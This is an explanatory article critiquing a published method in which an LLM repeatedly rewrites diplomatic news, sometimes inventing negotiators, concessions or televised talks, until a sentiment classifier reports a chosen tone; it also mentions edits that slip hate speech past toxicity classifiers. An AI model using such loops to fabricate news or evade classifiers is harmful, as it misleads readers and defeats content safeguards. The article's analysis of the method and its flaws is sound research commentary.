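# Using a language model to rewrite diplomatic news until a sentiment classifier reports a chosen tone

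## What does it mean to steer the tone of diplomatic news?

Steering the tone of diplomatic news means rewriting a report about dealings between states so that readers react to it more or less favorably, without changing the events it describes. Press officers do this by hand every day. *Interpreting Public Sentiment in Diplomacy Events* (Leyi Ouyang, 2025) describes a way to automate it. One program rewrites the report, another predicts the public's reaction to the result, and the rewriting continues until the prediction changes from negative to neutral or positive.

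An invented case shows what such a rewrite can look like. Two countries, Norland and Sudria, have held trade talks without result. One report runs:

> Three days of trade talks between Norland and Sudria collapsed in Geneva on Friday. Ministers failed to break the deadlock over farm tariffs and left without a deal. They will have to try again in March.

Another runs:

> Ministers from Norland and Sudria wrapped up three days of trade talks in Geneva on Friday and will meet again in March. They have not yet reached a deal because they still differ on farm tariffs.

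The two reports make the same claims about the place, the length of the talks, the subject of the quarrel, the failure to reach a deal and the next meeting. A sentiment classifier, a model that labels a text negative, neutral or positive, would almost certainly label the first report "negative" and most likely label the second "neutral". It works only from the wording, without access to the minutes. It learns from labelled examples which wordings go with which label, then computes a probability for each label on a new text and outputs the most probable one.

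The rewriting program is a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text and can write and rewrite text on instruction. An LLM can turn the first report into the second within seconds. The target tone is the label the user wants from the classifier, and the rewriting loop is the cycle of editing and scoring.

### Framing and counterfactual texts

Communication scholars call the difference between the two reports framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, objected that researchers used the word loosely and proposed that to frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them prominent in a text, so that readers lean towards a certain view of the problem, its cause, its moral character or its remedy. His example is the "cold war" frame in American news. Reports that used it presented foreign civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned the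 rebels as atheist aggressors and recommended US support for the other side.

In the Norland case, "collapsed" and "failed" present the outcome as a breakdown and the ministers as responsible for it. The softer version mentions the March meeting in its first sentence, so the reader learns of a remedy before the problem. Omission can also frame a story, and Entman thought it could matter as much as what a text includes. A third version could leave out the farm tariffs without making any remaining sentence false.

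The best-known evidence Entman cites is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the safe option as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same option as letting 400 people die, 22 percent chose it. This is an equivalency frame, which presents the same facts in more positive or negative terms. An emphasis frame changes which considerations the reader has in mind. *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction from earlier research. The two Norland reports use both kinds of frame.

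Entman also cautioned that a frame researchers find in a text may not influence anyone, because prominence depends partly on what readers already believe. Entman criticised analysts who add up a text's positive and negative statements and treat the total as its meaning. Modern classifiers weigh words in context instead of counting them, but a single label still doesn't show which facts the writer emphasised or played down.

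Ouyang's method also borrows the idea of a counterfactual text from research on explaining opaque models. A counterfactual text is a version of a report in which someone has changed a feature of the event, or of its description, to see how the prediction changes. For example, if replacing "collapsed" with "ended" changes the classifier's label, the word affected the prediction. Ouyang's changes go well beyond framing, and some alter the event itself, such as who negotiated or what one side offered. Such an edit may be a good experiment on a classifier, but it is a false report if published as news.

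### Tone, stance and reaction

Tone is a property of the wording, while stance is the side a text takes for or against a particular actor or policy. The two nearly always agree in a film review, but they often differ in politics, because people can support a cause by attacking its enemies. *Stance Detection* (2023), a practical guide to classifying political beliefs in text, gives the example of a delighted message about Donald Trump being out of the White House, which has a positive tone but a stance against Trump. Khatiwada and colleagues mention the opposite case, in which coverage of a protest uses negative language but takes a supportive stance.

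Text that favours its target is often not positive in tone. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) draws on a collection of tweets that annotators labelled for both stance and tone. Only about 35% of the tweets that favoured their target were positive in tone.

The gap between tone and stance also appears in writing about international conflict. Zafeiropoulos, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram*, compared 87,617 messages from eight pro-Israel and eight pro-Palestine channels. Both camps used the same vocabulary of death and victims, but the pro-Israel channels mostly used it in a neutral, report-like register, while the pro-Palestine channels were markedly more negative. All sixteen channels were partisan, so a neutral tone did not indicate a neutral source. Stance was also hard to classify automatically.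 The best of three methods agreed with human annotators on 72.1% of a hand-labelled sample, and the other two on little more than 60%.

In diplomatic news, a shift from negative to neutral tone is therefore weak evidence of a change in bias. "Sudria declined Norland's offer on farm tariffs" is calm, but it puts the responsibility on Sudria.

Reaction is what readers feel and say after reading the news. A Norland farmer who feared cheap imports will be glad to read that the talks collapsed, even if the report is worded as gloomily as possible. Balanced coverage can also draw a hostile reaction, because partisans tend to see it as biased against their own side. Khatiwada and colleagues discuss this tendency, which is known as the hostile media effect.

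Ouyang trained the classifier on news texts paired with the sentiment of the Reddit comments about them, so "negative" means that commenters will probably respond badly, whatever the tone of the article. A classifier of this kind is a public-sentiment proxy, a stand-in for real readers. Its only input is the text, so changing the prediction requires changing the words. The new prediction is evidence about how people would react only to the extent that the proxy matches real readers' reactions.

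### Why governments watch public sentiment, and how

According to Ouyang, the public's response matters because it influences leaders. Strong approval encourages them to aim higher and act more boldly, while disapproval makes them cautious or deters them from a controversial policy. If Norland's voters see Friday's outcome as a humiliation, Norland's minister has less room to make concessions in March. Foreign publics matter too. An essay on the history of American public diplomacy, published by the research lab AidData, treats reputation as a vital part of statecraft.

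The older way to learn what people thought was to ask them. The US Information Agency, which conducted American public diplomacy from 1953, had an Office of Research that assessed foreign attitudes to US policies and statements. According to Gale, which publishes the office's reports, the president and cabinet used them. A late-1970s memo in the U.S. State Department's historical series describes a cheap variant called the "rider" survey, which added about a dozen questions to national polls that commercial firms were already running. The department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* lists interviews, focus groups, mail surveys and content analysis, along with reports on how foreign media react.

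European institutions work in much the same way. A European Commission study of the EU's image combined a poll in ten partner countries with an analysis of the media, including social media. The *Update of the 2015 EU Perceptions Study* (2021), from the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), covered 13 countries and included focus groups of students. Think tanks also run polls. *The EU Is Now Viewed as Distinct from the US* (Zerka, 2026) reports on attitudes to the EU from a series of surveys that began in January 2023.

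Foreign policy analysts also use automatic tone scoring. A brief in Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* uses GDELT, a database that scores the tone of world news. The brief cites an earlier finding that Chinese publications in English had become more negative about Taiwan while articles in Mandarin had become more positive. Analysts took the difference as a hint that Beijing was not preparing for war. They used the scores to infer a government's intentions, not to choose words.

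Ouyang finds surveys and manual media analysis slow, laborious and unable to predict reactions. The last criticism is slightly overstated, since an official can test a draft statement on a focus group. But no ministry could test forty drafts that way in an afternoon, and none of the older methods produces the next draft.

### What Ouyang proposes

Ouyang, of South China Agricultural University's Zhujiang College, published the method in September 2025 to find out which features of a diplomatic event drive the public's response, and to identify changes to the narrative that would make the predicted response more favourable. By the classifier's labels, the loop achieved the second aim for 70% of the articles. Ouyang offers the method as a practical tool for diplomats, policymakers and communication specialists, and later adds civil servants and journalists. Journalists are an odd inclusion,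 since winning a government a good reception is not their job.

These users could apply the method before an event to rehearse the public's response to a planned initiative. They could also apply it afterwards to work out why the public responded badly and adjust the narrative for "crisis communication or public opinion guidance".

That last phrase has a history in Chinese official usage. In *Guidance of Public Opinion*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary, Bandurski traces it to the Communist Party's criticism of its former leader Zhao Ziyang after the crackdown of June 1989. The Party leadership believed that a lenient press policy had led newspapers to back the student protesters. Under the doctrine, when public opinion differs from the Party's position, the media must bring it back into line. Regulations in 2017 extended the duty of "correct guidance" to users of online chat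 groups. Ouyang does not cite the doctrine or name an official client, and the English phrase may be just a routine translation. Still, in the use Ouyang describes, somebody decides on the desired reaction first and then looks for the wording.

### Where public diplomacy ends

Public diplomacy is a government's effort to communicate directly with foreign publics. An influence operation is a coordinated effort, often by a state and often covert, to shape opinion in a target public. The definitions and techniques overlap. Zafeiropoulos and colleagues cite a study by Manor and Crilley, who identified fourteen frames in the Israeli foreign ministry's Twitter posts during the 2014 Gaza war. The ministry published those posts under its own name. According to a text from the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, other actors have since taken over the profession's techniques to deceive.

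Ördén and Pamment (2021), in *What Is So Foreign About Foreign Influence Operations?*, note that people usually judge whether public diplomacy is legitimate by its truthfulness, authenticity and intention. It becomes illegitimate when it deceives, for example by hiding who is speaking or spreading falsehoods. *What Is Public Diplomacy?*, in Baku Dialogues, similarly defines it as persuasion without coercion, conducted "for the most part openly".

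Suppose Norland's trade ministry runs the first report through the loop and gets the second. If it posts the result on its own website, this is ordinary public diplomacy. Sudrian readers know whose account it is and can discount it, although the ministry probably wouldn't mention that it had tuned the wording to a predicted reaction. If the same words appear on a site that poses as a Sudrian newspaper, they are just as true, but readers don't know who wrote them and so can't judge them properly. If the ministry signs a version in which the two sides settled the tariff question, it misrepresents what happened, even though readers know who is speaking. An edit that changes Norland's offer is a policy suggestion if made before the talks, but a fabrication if made afterward.

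Speakers often hide who they are. The EEAS (2026) tracks foreign information manipulation and interference, which it defines as manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour that is mostly not illegal. It mapped about 3,000 of the channels that recurred most often in its 2025 cases, of which 9.5% were official or state-controlled outlets. It classes the other 90.5% as covert, but describes most of these only as aligned with a state and has not attributed them to one. Summits, declarations and agreements are among the events that trigger such activity.

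A report that is true, signed and one-sided is harder to classify. Ördén and Pamment accept that the truth can deceive when someone amplifies one side at the expense of a fuller debate, and Entman's remarks on omission explain how. Asking what the speaker intended does little to settle the question, because if an analyst infers the intention from the message, any inconvenient message can start to look hostile. Ördén and Pamment would look instead at manipulative techniques, such as artificially inflated engagement, and would generally hold domestic actors to the same standard as foreign ones. By that standard, an analyst could not classify the softened Norland report just by reading it, and would also need to know who published it, under what name, and how it spread.

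## How does the rewriting loop work?

Ouyang trained the public-sentiment proxy on data from Reddit, taking both the reports and the reactions from the site, where users post links to news articles and comment on them. Each comment thread belongs to one post, so reactions are easy to match with the text that provoked them. Ouyang also expected people to be franker there because they write under pseudonyms.

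### From comments to a label

The dataset has about 8,000 posts on 21 diplomatic events, which Ouyang sorts into ten types of diplomacy. The examples include the G20 summit and the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, but also embassies' use of Facebook and South Korea's "K-pop diplomacy", which aren't events with a clear beginning or end. The published list of examples has 29 entries, so readers can't tell which 21 supplied the posts.

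An existing sentiment classifier first scores every comment. It outputs the probabilities that the comment is positive, neutral or negative, and Ouyang subtracts one from another:

s = P(positive) − P(negative)

The score s lies between −1 and +1. A comment scores about 0 if the classifier finds it neutral, but also if the classifier finds it equally likely to be positive or negative. Ouyang then averages the scores of all the comments under a post:

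S = Σ w·s / Σ w

Here w is the weight of a comment. It depends on the comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, so a comment that many users upvoted counts for more than one that nobody voted on.

Suppose someone posts the report in which the trade talks between Norland and Sudria "collapsed", and three people comment on it. The numbers are invented.

| Comment | P(positive) | P(negative) | s | Net votes |
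|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Three days of hotel bills and nothing to show for it." | 0.05 | 0.85 | −0.80 | 30 |
| "Good. That deal would have finished our farmers." | 0.75 | 0.15 | +0.60 | 15 |
| "At least they're still talking." | 0.45 | 0.25 | +0.20 | 5 |

If the weights are the net votes, then S = (30 × −0.80 + 15 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.20) / 50 = −14 / 50 = −0.28. Without weights, S would be 0 because the three scores cancel out.

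But Ouyang doesn't give the exact weights. Many analysts would use the logarithm of the votes, so that one very popular comment doesn't dominate the score. With the natural logarithm of net votes plus one, S in this example is −0.09. Ouyang also doesn't give the cut-offs that turn S into one of three classes. If scores between −0.1 and +0.1 counted as neutral, the same thread would be negative under the first weighting and neutral under the logarithmic one. Comments with more downvotes than upvotes are also a problem, because a negative weight would make a hostile comment count in the event's favour. Ouyang doesn't explain how the method handles them.

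Ouyang names bert-base-multilingual-uncased-sentiment as the classifier that scores the comments, and describes it as a three-class model trained on Chinese and English texts about international relations. But according to its documentation, NLP Town's model of that name rates product reviews from one to five stars in six European languages, and does not cover Chinese. On English reviews, it predicted the exact number of stars 67% of the time and came within one star 95% of the time. Ouyang may have trained it further on diplomatic material. If not, the labels came from a model built for product reviews, and Ouyang does not explain how its five classes were converted to three.

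People don't discuss foreign ministers the way they discuss products, so a classifier trained on product reviews could easily mistake a sarcastic "Great work, ministers" for praise. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) collected 9,947 top comments on news articles about COVID-19 from 207 Reddit communities. An LLM labeled about 22% of them sarcastic, and its labels had held up well in a manual check.

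Ouyang mentions no check of the labels by human readers. Because one model is trained on another's labels, it is likely to reproduce any systematic errors in them. *Modeling Public Perceptions of Science in Media* (2025) describes a similar model that also takes the title and body of a news article as input but was trained on human annotators' judgements.

### The public-sentiment proxy

Ouyang trained the public-sentiment proxy by fine-tuning BERT on the labelled posts. BERT is a language model that learned general patterns of language by filling in missing words in a very large collection of text, and fine-tuning means training such a model further on examples of one particular task. The fine-tuned model doesn't need comments, so it can label a report that nobody has read yet.

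Ouyang compared BERT with four alternatives. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory. A CNN picks out short, informative word patterns. Sentence-BERT is a variant of BERT designed to compare the meanings of sentences. Llama-1.1B is a small LLM with 1.1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The table shows the share of correct predictions Ouyang reports for each.

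| Model | Title only | Title and full text |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 56% | 57% |
| CNN | 55% | 59% |
| BERT | 60% | 70% |
| Sentence-BERT | 48% | 62% |
| Llama-1.1B | 55% | 58% |

Every model did better with the full text. Sentence-BERT gained the most, which Ouyang attributes to its earlier training on comparing meanings. Ouyang suspects that Llama did poorly because there were too few diplomatic examples to adapt its general knowledge. About 60% of the articles in the final BERT model's test set were negative, so always answering "negative" would have been right about 60% of the time. If all five models were tested on the same mix, only BERT and Sentence-BERT did better than that, and only with the full text.

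Predicting reactions from a news text is hard for much larger models too. Wen and colleagues asked two of Google's Gemini models to write a typical Reddit comment on each article in their collection. The attitude of the simulated comment matched the real reaction in 59% to 63% of cases, and naming the community in the prompt made little consistent difference. Even the most upvoted real comment matched in only 68%. Ouyang's task concerns a weighted average instead of individual comments, but these results suggest how much readers of the same article disagree.

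Ouyang also found disagreement between communities. Communities interested in politics had an average score of 0.53 when discussing digital diplomacy, while those interested in economics averaged −0.10 when discussing humanitarian diplomacy. The proxy makes a single prediction for Reddit users in general, regardless of which audience the ministry is trying to reach.

### Five categories of edit

In the other half of the loop, an LLM that Ouyang doesn't name rewrites the report. Ouyang instructs it to act as an expert in diplomatic communication and make one specified change, while keeping the core facts, a plausible story and a similar length. With the help of unnamed domain experts, Ouyang drew up 14 such changes in advance and grouped them into five categories.

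**Participants.** The LLM can replace the lead negotiator with a more dovish one, add stakeholders to the talks or exclude certain parties. Ouyang bases this category on research into how audiences identify with media characters, and reasons that how the public perceives the character of the people involved affects how it receives a message. In the Norland case, a conciliatory former ambassador might replace the trade minister.

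The LLM can change the process described in the news by making the negotiations more transparent, changing the timing of an initiative or altering the use of sanctions and incentives. This draws on procedural justice, the theory that people accept decisions more readily if they consider the procedure fair, even if they dislike the result. Ouyang cites *Procedural Justice, Legitimacy, and the Effective Rule of Law*, in which Tyler (2003) argued that police and courts can win cooperation through good decision-making and decent treatment instead of relying on force. Tyler was writing about people who deal with the authorities themselves. A Reddit user who reads about talks in Geneva doesn't deal with either ministry, so applying the theory to such readers needs separate evidence.

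**Communication.** The LLM can make official statements more conciliatory or more assertive, change how public the talks are, or describe the key issues in different terms. This category, which includes replacing "collapsed" with "ended", is the closest to framing as Entman described it. But some of these edits change the facts as well as the wording, such as describing a minister who spoke sharply as speaking gently.

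**Substance** edits change the concessions that a side offers or demands, the main stated objective, or the nature and scope of an agreement. Ouyang cites no particular theory for them. They are meant to show how the public responds to different policies and arguments.

The LLM can change the context of the event by moving it to another place or altering the symbolic gestures and protocol. Norland and Sudria might meet in a border town instead of Geneva, and their ministers might shake hands for the cameras. Ouyang again appeals to framing, and also to priming, in which people judge by the standards a story makes prominent. For example, heavy coverage of a climate summit may lead voters to judge a leader's whole foreign policy by the climate record. That effect is only distantly related to changing where ministers meet or whether they shake hands.

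The theories explain why these categories are on the list, but the algorithm doesn't use the theories and would run the same way with any other list of edits. Most of the 14 changes alter the event itself, despite the instruction to keep the core facts.

### The algorithm

The user supplies a report and a target tone. The LLM makes an edit from the first category, and the proxy labels the result. If the label equals the target, the loop stops and returns the new text. Otherwise it keeps the edited text and passes it to the LLM again with an instruction from the next category. In symbols, with D₀ for the original report and c₁ to c₅ for the five categories:

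Dₖ = LLM(Dₖ₋₁, cₖ)

The loop returns the first Dₖ that the proxy labels with the target tone. If D₅ still has the wrong label, the loop reports failure. An article therefore goes through at most five edits and five predictions. The loop also records every version and its label.

The LLM makes the edit that the list prescribes, and the loop uses the proxy's prediction only to determine when to stop. The instructions, as Ouyang describes them, contain neither the target tone nor the proxy's prediction for the previous version. Some of the prescribed edits, such as making the negotiator "more dovish", lean in a favourable direction, but others, such as changing the location, could push the prediction either way. The loop doesn't compare alternative versions to choose the best one, and it doesn't go back when an edit makes the prediction worse.

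An example run on the first Norland report, in which the talks "collapsed", shows the consequences. The target tone is neutral. The run and its probabilities are invented.

| Version | Edit | P(negative) | P(neutral) | P(positive) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₀ | None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 | Negative |
| D₁ | Participants: a veteran conciliator leads Norland's team | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.09 | Negative |
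| D₂ | Process: television cameras follow the talks | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.11 | Negative |
| D₃ | Communication: milder terms for the outcome | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.15 | Neutral |

The loop stops at D₃, without trying substance or context, and returns something like this:

> Norland's chief negotiator, a veteran conciliator, and a delegation from Sudria ended three days of televised trade talks in Geneva on Friday. They still differ on farm tariffs, have not yet reached a deal and will meet again in March.

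Ministers led the real talks, and nobody televised them. Both inventions come from edits that did not change the label, and they are still in the text because the loop never removes an edit. Perhaps the milder wording would have been enough without them. The run can't settle that, since the proxy never saw the milder wording on its own. It is also possible that the third edit worked only because the first two had already lowered the negative probability. (In a separate experiment Ouyang did apply each of the 14 changes by itself.)

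The winning margin in this run is three percentage points. The loop would treat a fifty-point margin the same way, because its stopping rule uses only the label.

If the user had asked for a positive label, the loop would have continued. The substance edit might have added a partial agreement between the two countries on dairy products, and the context edit might have added a warm handshake. Each extra step further changes the event described.

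The published description leaves several choices open. Each category contains two or three possible changes, and Ouyang doesn't explain which of them the loop picks. The stopping rule is also inconsistent. The algorithm requires an exact match with the target, so if the target were "neutral", it would keep editing a text whose label had changed directly to "positive". In the experiment, however, Ouyang counted either label as a success. The order of the categories is uncertain too. Ouyang lists them in the algorithm as participants, process, communication, substance and context, but describes the first three steps of the experiment as participants, context and communication. In the second order, the loop would add a new location or gesture to the Norland report before softening its wording, and the final text would contain different inventions.

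### Earlier work on flipping a classifier

Ouyang took the idea of a counterfactual text from research several years older. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted to give people a usable explanation of automated decisions about them. In their example, a system refuses someone a loan because their income is £30,000, but would have granted it at £45,000. Ideally the explanation names the smallest change that reverses the decision, so that the applicant can see what mattered. They also stressed that such an explanation describes only what the system "believes", which may not match reality.

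Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, applied the idea to text. Their program hides some of the words and has a language model fill the gaps in a way that suits the opposite label. It searches for the smallest share of words it can replace, and stops at the first version that changes the classifier's label. On film reviews, it flipped every label and changed 17.3% of the words on average. One edit left a review full of praise but changed its score from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier switched to "negative". The method was meant to expose faults in classifiers, and edits like this showed that this one relied heavily on numerical ratings.

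The most similar recent method is *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026). An LLM rewrites a text and a classifier checks it, repeating until the text gets the target label or the process reaches its round limit. The purpose is again to explain classifiers, and also to produce extra training examples for them. Each new attempt uses both the previous version and the original. Wang and colleagues found a trade-off between reaching the target label and preserving the original meaning. With one LLM, the most successful variant reached the target label for 97.5% of news articles, with a similarity to the original of 0.46 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. A simpler method that made a single attempt succeeded for only 41.6% but kept a similarity of 0.71.

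Ouyang's loop shares the basic cycle, but it neither searches for the smallest edit nor penalizes large ones, and it does not report how far the final text has moved from the original. In explanatory work, a large edit is a poor result even when it flips the label, because nobody can tell which part of it changed the label. Ross and colleagues could discard the altered film review once it had exposed the fault, whereas Ouyang offers the altered narrative as a model for what officials might do or publish. Ross and colleagues had warned of a related misuse, in which someone makes small edits to hate speech so that it gets past a classifier for toxic language.

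Another difference is that Ouyang ran no control for the effect of rewriting alone, so some of the loop's flips may occur simply because an LLM has rewritten the article. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) included such a comparison. An LLM revised the latest message to a Reddit user in discussions about AI models, and then an LLM predicted that user's stance again. Some revisions added arguments, while others only paraphrased the message. If a full step from negative to neutral counts as 100%, the added arguments moved the predicted stance by 44.8% on average and the paraphrases by −4%, so rewriting alone had little effect. Zhang and colleagues explicitly limit their findings to the simulator and don't claim to show changes in real opinion.

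Human editors can judge whether a text's sentiment has really changed, which the loop cannot do. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and the reverse, without unnecessary changes. The researchers read the results and rejected reviews whose sentiment was still the same. One classifier labelled 79.3% of the original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones, because it had learned to rely on incidental features such as a film's genre. After training on both sets, it labelled 81.7% of the original reviews and 92.0% of the revised ones correctly.

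*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language models, distinguishes two kinds of example that researchers often confuse. An edit that changes both the correct label and the classifier's prediction produces a counterfactual example, while one that changes only the prediction produces an adversarial example. By that definition, the film review with the altered score is arguably adversarial, although it came from a method for explanation. For a diplomatic report, the correct label is how Reddit users would actually react to the new version. The loop stops and records a success whenever the classifier reports the chosen tone, even if those users would be just as annoyed as before. In that case it has found an error by the classifier, and the text is counterfactual only if they would like the new version better.

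## What does the 70% success rate measure?

Ouyang ran the rewriting loop on 2,760 articles with a negative predicted reaction. The public-sentiment proxy eventually labelled an edited version of 1,911 of them neutral or positive, or 69.2%, which Ouyang rounds to 70%. The other 849 were still labelled negative after the last allowed edit.

In this experiment, success means that one classifier's label for an article changed. Ouyang didn't show the articles to readers before or after editing, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that the method "successfully shifted public sentiment". Ouyang also counts neutral and positive labels together, and the published results don't give the split.

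### Which edits changed the label?

Ouyang breaks the 1,911 successes down by the category of the last edit before the label changed. In a separate test, Ouyang applied each of the 14 prescribed changes on its own to 2,822 negative articles.

| Category | Articles flipped in the loop | Share of all 2,760 | Average success rate of a single edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 577 | 20.9% | 9.9% |
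| Context | 547 | 19.8% | 17.0% |
| Communication | 352 | 12.8% | 18.5% |
| Substance | 234 | 8.5% | 17.1% |
| Process | 201 | 7.3% | 10.5% |

Ouyang infers from the loop's counts that changes to the people involved and to the setting are "the most powerful levers for sentiment change". Yet participants edits did worst when applied alone, which Ouyang considers a challenge to theories of diplomacy that centre on individual actors. The order of the steps is a simpler explanation for the difference. The loop always began with participants, so it tried those edits on all 2,760 articles, including the ones that almost any edit would have flipped, and tried later categories only on the articles that had not yet flipped.

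The single-edit test avoids this problem and is the more informative half of the experiment. The 14 changes flipped an average of 14.4% of articles. Changing the tone of official statements flipped the most, at 24.88%. Changing symbolic gestures flipped 24.10%, the event's primary objective 21.62%, and the description of the key issues 20.80%. Changing the location flipped only 9.85%, and excluding parties from the talks only 6.17%. In the case of Norland and Sudria, adding a handshake for the cameras would therefore be more likely to flip the article than moving the talks from Geneva to a border town.

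Ouyang concludes that surface changes of language work better than changes to how a negotiation is run, but the results only partly support this. Changing the objective is hardly a surface change, yet it did slightly better than describing the issues in different terms. Changing how public the talks are belongs to the communication category, but it flipped the predicted sentiment in only 9.78% of cases. A model that predicts sentiment from text is also likely to respond strongly to warm and cold words, so the high rate for tone may reveal more about such models than about the public.

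### How reliable is the classifier?

Ouyang reports 70% accuracy for the proxy, but the detailed results for the same model imply a lower figure. Those results include each label's recall (the share of articles with that label that the proxy identified) and precision (the share of the proxy's uses of that label that were correct). A prediction counts as correct if it matches the label computed from the Reddit comments.

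| Label from the comments | Test articles | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 849 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Neutral | 274 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Positive | 288 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Multiplying each recall by the number of articles gives the number of correct predictions, and dividing by the total gives the accuracy:

(0.88 × 849 + 0.10 × 274 + 0.48 × 288) / 1,411 ≈ 913 / 1,411 ≈ 64.7%

Rounding in the published recalls could raise this to 65.2% at most. Always answering "negative" would have scored 60.2%. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, so any calculation from them is approximate. The recalls and precisions imply about 1,353 predictions, but the proxy must have made 1,411, and rounding doesn't explain the difference.

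Three-way accuracy is a slightly harsh test of the proxy, since Ouyang's definition of success only requires it to distinguish negative articles from the rest. The proxy does better at that, classifying about 1,060 of the 1,411 test articles correctly, or 75%. It labelled about 996 articles negative, 249 of them wrongly, and missed 102 negative ones.

These errors affect both which articles enter the loop and which rewrites count as successes. About a quarter of the test articles that the proxy labelled negative had neutral or positive comments. If the same held for the 2,760 articles in the main experiment, almost 700 of them had no negative reception to correct. When the loop "succeeded" with one of these, it replaced a wrong prediction with one that already matched the original article's comments.

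The error rate in the main experiment may have been different, because most of its articles can't have come from the test set, which contained only about 1,000 articles that the proxy labelled negative. Ouyang doesn't say where the rest of the experiment's articles came from. They probably include some that the proxy was trained on, and a classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on its training articles, partly because it has memorised some of them. But editing a memorised article might change its label merely by making the text less like the original.

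The proxy's neutral label is unreliable. The proxy identified only about 27 of the 274 neutral articles, and when it labeled an article neutral, it was wrong 60% of the time. Ouyang attributes this to a shortage of neutral examples in the training data. However, the test set contains almost as many neutral articles as positive ones, and the proxy identified nearly half of the positive ones. If the training data had a similar mix, scarcity can't be the whole explanation. The label may be part of the problem, because it covers both mild and divided threads, and the articles behind them need not have anything in common.

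The answers treated as correct also come from a model, a comment scorer with the same name as NLP Town's classifier for product reviews. The 65% therefore measures how often one classifier's output matches another classifier's rating of the comments, not a human reader's.

A classifier can also judge articles correctly but misjudge edits to them. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, avoided this problem by using data from the news site Upworthy, which had shown several headlines for the same article to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks. They asked an LLM with 8 billion parameters which of two headlines it would click. It picked the more successful one in 53.7% of 2,892 pairs, barely better than chance. After training on records of real clicks, the same model was right in 86.5%.

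This result partly favours Ouyang, whose proxy also learned from what an audience did. But only the headline varied in the Upworthy tests, so a model trained on them learns what a change of wording does. Two Reddit posts about the same summit differ in outlet, date and community as well as in wording. A classifier trained on such posts may learn that articles that mention sanctions attract angry comments. If an LLM then removes the mention of sanctions from a report, the predicted reaction improves, although the commenters may have been angry about something else. The proxy's accuracy on unedited articles doesn't indicate how often this happens.

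The verdict on a flip can depend heavily on who or what judges it, so a second classifier would have been a useful and easy check. *Truth or Twist* (2025) compared human and LLM judgements on whether counterfactual texts had changed their label. For texts from one dataset, the human annotators judged that the label had changed every time, while the LLMs did so less often. Barbu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Support of StratCom*, had five LLMs assess the sentiment towards people, places and events in 19 English-language news articles, many of them about damage to a Baltic gas pipeline. Reviewers accepted between 62% and 100% of the assessments, depending on the model and on what it was assessing. The sample is small, but it consists of the kind of security news that a foreign ministry might want to influence.

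### The effect of repeated attempts

The 70% is a cumulative figure, since each article gets up to five chances. If every attempt flips a share p of the articles that are still negative, then n attempts flip a total share of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each edit has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent edits succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%, close to the reported 70%.

The published counts let readers compare this with what happened at each step. The order of the steps is uncertain, so the table covers both the order the results suggest and the order in the printed algorithm. For each order, it shows the share of the remaining articles that each step flipped.

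| Step | Order in the results | Share flipped | Order in the algorithm | Share flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participants | 20.9% | Participants | 20.9% |
| 2 | Context | 25.1% | Process | 9.2% |
| 3 | Communication | 21.5% | Communication | 17.8% |
| 4 | Substance | 18.2% | Substance | 14.4% |
| 5 | Process | 19.1% | Context | 39.2% |

If the edits were applied in the order given in the results, each of the five steps flipped roughly a fifth of the remaining articles, as one would expect if the content of the edit hardly mattered. If they were applied in the algorithm's order, process edits did little, while context edits flipped 39.2% of the articles that had resisted the four earlier edits. Applied alone to fresh articles, context edits flipped only 17.0%. The earlier edits might have made the articles easier to flip, but such a jump at the last step is odd, and it may just mean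 that the experiment didn't follow the algorithm's printed order.

Under either order, the first step doesn't match the single-edit test. Both orders start with participants edits, so the loop applied them to unaltered articles, as Ouyang did when testing them alone. They flipped 20.9% of articles in the loop but 9.9% on average in the test, where the best of the three participants edits flipped only 11.9%. The loop may have tried several participants edits before moving on, or the LLM may have combined them, since the algorithm as printed gives it only the category name. If the loop did try several edits per category, each article had more than five chances to flip.

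The number of attempts doesn't matter to someone who only wants a favourable label, but it affects what the success rate can show about diplomacy. At 20% per attempt, a sixth edit would have flipped about 170 of the 849 articles that stayed negative, so which articles count as resistant depends on how many edits are tried. This weakens Ouyang's suggestion that these articles may be inherently resistant because of facts or narrative structures that no edit can honestly remove.

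The stopping rule adds to the problem because a chance change to the target label counts as a success, and no later change can reverse it. Suppose some harmless rewordings of the Norland report lead the proxy to label it neutral, and others return the label to negative. The loop stops at the first neutral label and records a success, without rewording that version further to see whether the label holds.

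### How much would rewriting alone achieve?

Every edit in Ouyang's experiment makes the prescribed change but also has an LLM reword the whole article. To separate these effects, one could run the loop again with the same LLM, stopping rule and number of attempts, but instruct the LLM only to reword the article. Ouyang did not run this control. The prescribed changes would account for most of the 69% success rate if the control flipped 10% of the articles, but very little of it if the control flipped 60%.

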